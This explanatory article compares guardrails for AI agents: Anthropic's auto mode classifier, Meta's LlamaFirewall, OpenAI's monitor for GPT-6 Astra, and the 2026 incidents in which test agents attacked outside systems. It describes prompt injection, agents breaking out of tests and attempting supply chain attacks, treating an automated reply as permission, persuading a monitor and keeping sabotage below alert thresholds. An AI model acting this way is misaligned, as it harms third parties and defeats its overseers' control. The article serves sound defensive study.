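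The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in an environment built for the study, where a mistake couldn't damage anything of their own. But the gap is so wide that this probably doesn't explain all of it. The result supports replacing hurried approval with a classifier, but not replacing careful review, and Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes themselves.

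Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

The classifier did worse in tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into recorded coding sessions. It missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. The improvement extended to attacks Anthropic had never seen, where the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed.

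Another test shows that it can be hard to separate a guardrail's contribution from the model's. Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the attempts succeeded. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even without permission checks, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. OpenAI's Codex provides clearer evidence that an outside check helps. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time when it had full access and 5.8% when Auto-review checked its commands. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. Willison, who worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage, called Anthropic's claims big.

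### Meta's LlamaFirewall reads the agent's reasoning

Meta released LlamaFirewall in April 2025 as a free set of checks for other developers' agents. Chennabasappa and colleagues illustrate it with a travel-planning agent that reads a review page containing a hidden instruction to send the user's chat history to a stranger. PromptGuard 2, a small classifier, screens the page for the typical wording of such attacks and can remove it before the agent reads it. If PromptGuard 2 misses the instruction, AlignmentCheck compares the agent's actions with the user's request and can stop the run when the agent starts summarising private messages instead of planning the trip.

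Meta's AlignmentCheck is a language model that reads the agent's chain of thought as well as its actions. Meta includes the chain of thought because hijacking may show up as a change in the agent's goal before the agent takes any harmful action. Anthropic deliberately withholds the chain of thought from its own classifier.

The team tested both checks on AgentDojo, a public collection of 97 agent tasks with matching attacks.

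| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

Together, the checks stopped about 90% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but also about 11% of the tasks that the agent would otherwise have completed. AlignmentCheck accounted for nearly all of the lost tasks and was also much slower than PromptGuard.

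The team ran the checks on recordings of ten models. A recorded agent can't respond to a block, so every false alarm counted as a failed task, even though a live agent might have found another way to finish. The attackers couldn't respond to blocks either, and they had used only one style of attack, so the security figures may be too favourable.

LlamaFirewall's third check, CodeShield, looks for insecure code, which an agent can write even without an attacker. It applies fixed rules in two stages. A fast scan takes about 60 milliseconds and resolves roughly 90% of cases, and a more thorough scan examines the rest. On a hand-labelled set, 96% of its warnings were correct, and it found 79% of the insecure code. CodeShield can reject a program before it runs, but it won't catch secure code that does something the user never wanted.

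### OpenAI's monitor for tool-using work

Like Meta's AlignmentCheck, OpenAI's monitor for GPT-6 Astra reads the agent's chain of thought, but it also reads the results that tools return. OpenAI runs it on all external use in which Astra calls tools, and says this takes significant computing power. It differs from auto mode's classifier in what it reads and when it acts.

| Check | Agent's chain of thought | Tool results | Timing |
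|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode's classifier | Withheld | Withheld | Before each riskier action |
| AlignmentCheck, as tested | Read | Withheld | At each step of the run |
| OpenAI's monitor for Astra | Read | Read | Alongside the agent |

Users of ChatGPT and Codex may be able to resume a task the monitor has paused, but a task run through the API stops. OpenAI warns that false alarms can also interrupt long tasks that don't appear to involve cybersecurity.

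OpenAI's tests give some support to both designs. In one set, staff told Astra to sabotage OpenAI's own safety systems, rebuilt in an isolated environment, while it did real programming work. Monitors that read its actions caught far more sabotage than those that read only its chain of thought. Almost no sabotage escaped a monitor that read everything and flagged readily. In one case, however, a monitor with full access accepted Astra's claim that a prohibited change was a permitted test. Anthropic withholds the agent's text to try to prevent this kind of persuasion.

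Detection also has to lead to action. OpenAI's production system gives each problem a priority and pages the security team only for those with the highest priority. OpenAI found that Astra had some success in keeping its sabotage below that level.

Astra's chain of thought reveals less than its predecessor's, but its actions reveal more, which favours monitors that read actions. This is partly because Astra is less skilled at concealment, and a later model might be better at it. In one test, Astra leaked the same confidential figures as GPT-5.6 Sol but hid them less skilfully. Monitors that read actions may also miss misconduct such as deliberately poor research, because the agent's actions can look just like honest mistakes.

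### Which guardrails were active in the July incidents?

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests run by OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In each case, testers had asked the agents to solve hacking exercises, and the agents attacked systems outside those exercises.

| Tests run by | Production safeguards | Access to outside systems |
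|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Evidently not in force | The agents broke out of the test |
| Anthropic | Not established | Open by mistake |
| AISI | Cyber classifiers off on purpose | Open on purpose |

The OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes that the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented this, which implies that they weren't fully in force during the evaluation. This is OpenAI's own judgement in hindsight, and blocked agents might have tried something else. OpenAI later paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring, which suggests that it didn't consider production classifiers sufficient.

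Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations because a mistake left an outside contractor's test environment connected to the open internet. The article doesn't report whether Claude's production classifiers were running. It identifies one missing safeguard, isolation, which would have kept the agents away from real targets whatever they tried to do.

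AISI has described its own case in the most detail. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, in 10 of which agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The runs weren't independent, because some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project.

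AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do, and had given the agents internet access to download tools. Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. The instructions named the systems in scope and several that weren't, as OpenAI points out, but nothing enforced them. AISI adds that it hadn't specifically told the agents to leave the rest of the internet alone.

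Also, nothing was monitoring the runs as they happened. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security software detected unusual data leaving the network. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. A volunteer who maintained the targeted project had already rejected the malicious code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance.

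AISI is now adding detailed network controls to these tests, along with a monitor that can block actions during a run. Neither depends on the developer's classifiers. Testers will keep switching those off because they can't measure a dangerous skill if a guardrail blocks it. Network controls also don't have to judge what the agent intends.

AISI stresses that nobody can buy the models in the configurations it tested. The closest equivalent outside a laboratory is probably the verified access that developers give security professionals, with some classifiers relaxed. Those users have the most reason to run agents in their own sandbox.

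### What the September test of Astra measured

AISI then built a simulation based on what had happened. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet, so the agent couldn't reach any real system. AISI counted how often the agent completed a supply chain attack, which means corrupting software that other people rely on. In the results, published on 28 September, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

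The test measures the model's disposition, or what it tends to do when nothing stops it. AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, and OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour. For the deployed system, the rate in the same situation would be

P(completed attack) = P(model carries it through if unchecked) × P(safeguards fail to stop it)

The test estimates only the first factor. If the safeguards stopped 95% of such attacks, the 29.2% would fall to about 1.5%. Ordinary users seldom put an agent in a situation like this, so even that figure would be a poor measure of everyday risk.

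A model's disposition still matters to anyone who designs its safeguards. Astra's safeguards would have to miss attacks at less than a quarter of the rate that GPT-5.6 Sol's do to leave the same risk.

Astra attacked much less often when its instructions were clearer. In what appears to be an earlier count, OpenAI reports that it attacked in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. Astra also often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval, even when it had noted in its chain of thought that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission is only a safeguard if someone is there to refuse, which is a good reason for Claude Code to end the process when no user is present.

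The main reason to doubt the result is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the test is much weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly concluded that real systems were simulated.

OpenAI's own test produced the opposite ranking of the two models. It placed tempting but forbidden targets alongside very difficult hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on those targets in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. Both tests ran without production safeguards. Whether a model misbehaves evidently depends on the particular temptation, so neither percentage is a general rate of misconduct.

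In December 2026, AISI tested capability instead, by telling models to take over a simulated company network with strong defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had again disabled the models' safeguards, and no person or AI system was responding to alerts on the network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, so a working monitor would have had a long time to notice the attack.
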